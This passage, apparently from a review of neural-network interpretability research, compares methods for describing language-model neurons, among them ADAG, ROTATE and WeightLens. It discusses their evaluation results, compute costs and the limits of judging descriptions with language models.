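If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push towards different answers therefore tend to end up in different groups. The system counts negative similarities as zero.

For each group, a language model writes candidate descriptions of the inputs and, separately, of the outputs. The system scores each description by simulation, using contributions instead of activations, and keeps the best. On eight groups that people had selected for the Dallas question, the model's input descriptions scored an average of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for a human expert's. For output descriptions, the model averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648.

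The model's lead on outputs is less impressive than it looks, because its score is the best of 20 attempts, picked with the same measure that the comparison uses. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions from them, so it may have favoured its own way of describing things. The comparison would be fairer if the expert also had several attempts, or if a different model made the predictions.

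Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to group and describe the neurons without human help, then switched off one group at a time. The model normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled as producing the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both changes are what one would expect from the labels. But most groups had little effect on the top answers when switched off individually, so the interventions support only some of the labels.

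ADAG's descriptions are also specific to one set of prompts. A group of neurons that helps name capitals in these questions may do something else on text from a novel. The descriptions therefore give more information about the neurons' role in one task than Transluce's labels do, but less about the rest of their behaviour.

### Descriptions from the weights

A network's weights don't depend on the text researchers run through it, so descriptions based on weights could avoid the problem of an unusual probing dataset. But projecting a polysemantic neuron's weights into vocabulary space gives a mix of tokens from several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method intended to separate these concepts.

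ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from all the others. A neuron that promotes one clear concept should have very high scores for a few related tokens and low scores for the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this in two models, using neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The typical one of these neurons had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other.

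The method starts from one of the neuron's lists of weights, w, and looks for a nearby direction v that minimises

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine(w, v)

The first term favours directions that affect a few tokens strongly, and the second keeps v close to w. The method then hides the tokens that v affects most and repeats the search, 50 times in all. Each direction should correspond to one concept, and a language model writes a description for it.

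Each neuron in these models has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights, and ROTATE works on any of the three. Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma-2 2B. To test descriptions of what activates a neuron, they had a language model write 40 sentences that fitted each description and 40 that did not. The fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 46% to 71% of ROTATE's descriptions, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on autoencoder features and 17% to 25% of random ones.

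They also removed single directions from the weights. When they removed the input direction that best matched a text, the neuron's activation on that text fell towards zero, while removing other directions left it almost unchanged. Part of this result follows from the method, because the activation depends on how well the weights match the text, and they removed the best match. Removing an output direction made its own tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in text that the model produced from the neuron's output weights, and other directions' tokens 14% to 24% more frequent. This tests what the weights contain, but not how much the neuron matters when the model reads ordinary text.

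To describe a whole neuron, ROTATE combines up to 50 of these smaller descriptions, all from the input weights. A judge read text that activated the neuron and chose the better of two descriptions. When the text activated the neuron moderately, the judge preferred ROTATE's description to Transluce's in 63% to 69% of comparisons. When the text was of the kind used to write the descriptions and activated the neuron most strongly, ROTATE's descriptions nearly tied with those that combined activating text and vocabulary projection.

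These comparisons show only that ROTATE covers more of what activates the neuron. The judge received no text on which the neuron was inactive, so the test did not penalize overly broad descriptions. Neither the combined description nor the test used the output weights. The search for directions uses only the weights, but the method still needs some text, because the model that describes each direction receives activating examples as well as tokens.

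WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, doesn't need a language model to write its descriptions, but it works on fewer units. It applies to transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a whole layer using features that are rarely active. It looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, runs each one through the model, and keeps those that activate the feature. It found descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma-2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the other features probably depend on context, which a single token lacks.

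Golimblevskaia and colleagues can add the tokens that a feature promotes to its description, but their method doesn't check these tokens the way it checks inputs. When they steered features, descriptions from every method matched the outputs poorly in most layers. They attribute this to redundancy, since other features can have much of the same effect, and suggest testing groups of features.

### Costs, judges and missing words

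Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding activating text for all the neurons in Gemma-2 2B takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, even with a small sample of 3.2 million tokens. They estimate 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for vocabulary projection, about 140 times fewer. Neither figure includes the operations used by the language model that writes the descriptions.

Their estimate for steering, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations, seems too low. Steering needs a separate run of 1,024 tokens for each neuron, so at the rate they assume, that many operations would cover only about eight of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons. Steering therefore takes less compute than finding activating text for up to about 3,000 neurons, but steering all of them would take over 70 times as much. Following a neuron's effect beyond the next token takes even more compute. Golimblevskaia and colleagues generated 15 tokens per example,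 each of which needed a forward and a backward pass.

All of these evaluations except direct interventions depend on language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and a statistical test supported using it in place of a human annotator. Six students also rated descriptions directly, and their ratings showed the same overall pattern, favoring activating text for inputs and vocabulary projection for outputs. These checks make it less likely that the main result comes from biases in the judge. However, a high score may still reflect the model's skill at finding patterns instead of a good description, a problem Feldhus and Kopf point out for simulators.

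Vocabulary projection and lists of promoted tokens can describe only what tokens express, and there may be no suitable token for a neuron that tracks a word's position in a sentence. The plural-subject neurons in Pythia-1B might be hard to describe for a different reason. They affect the verb through an attention head, which a direct projection of their output weights leaves out. Measuring how the choice between "is" and "are" changes with such a neuron's activation would describe its effect better than a list of the tokens it promotes.
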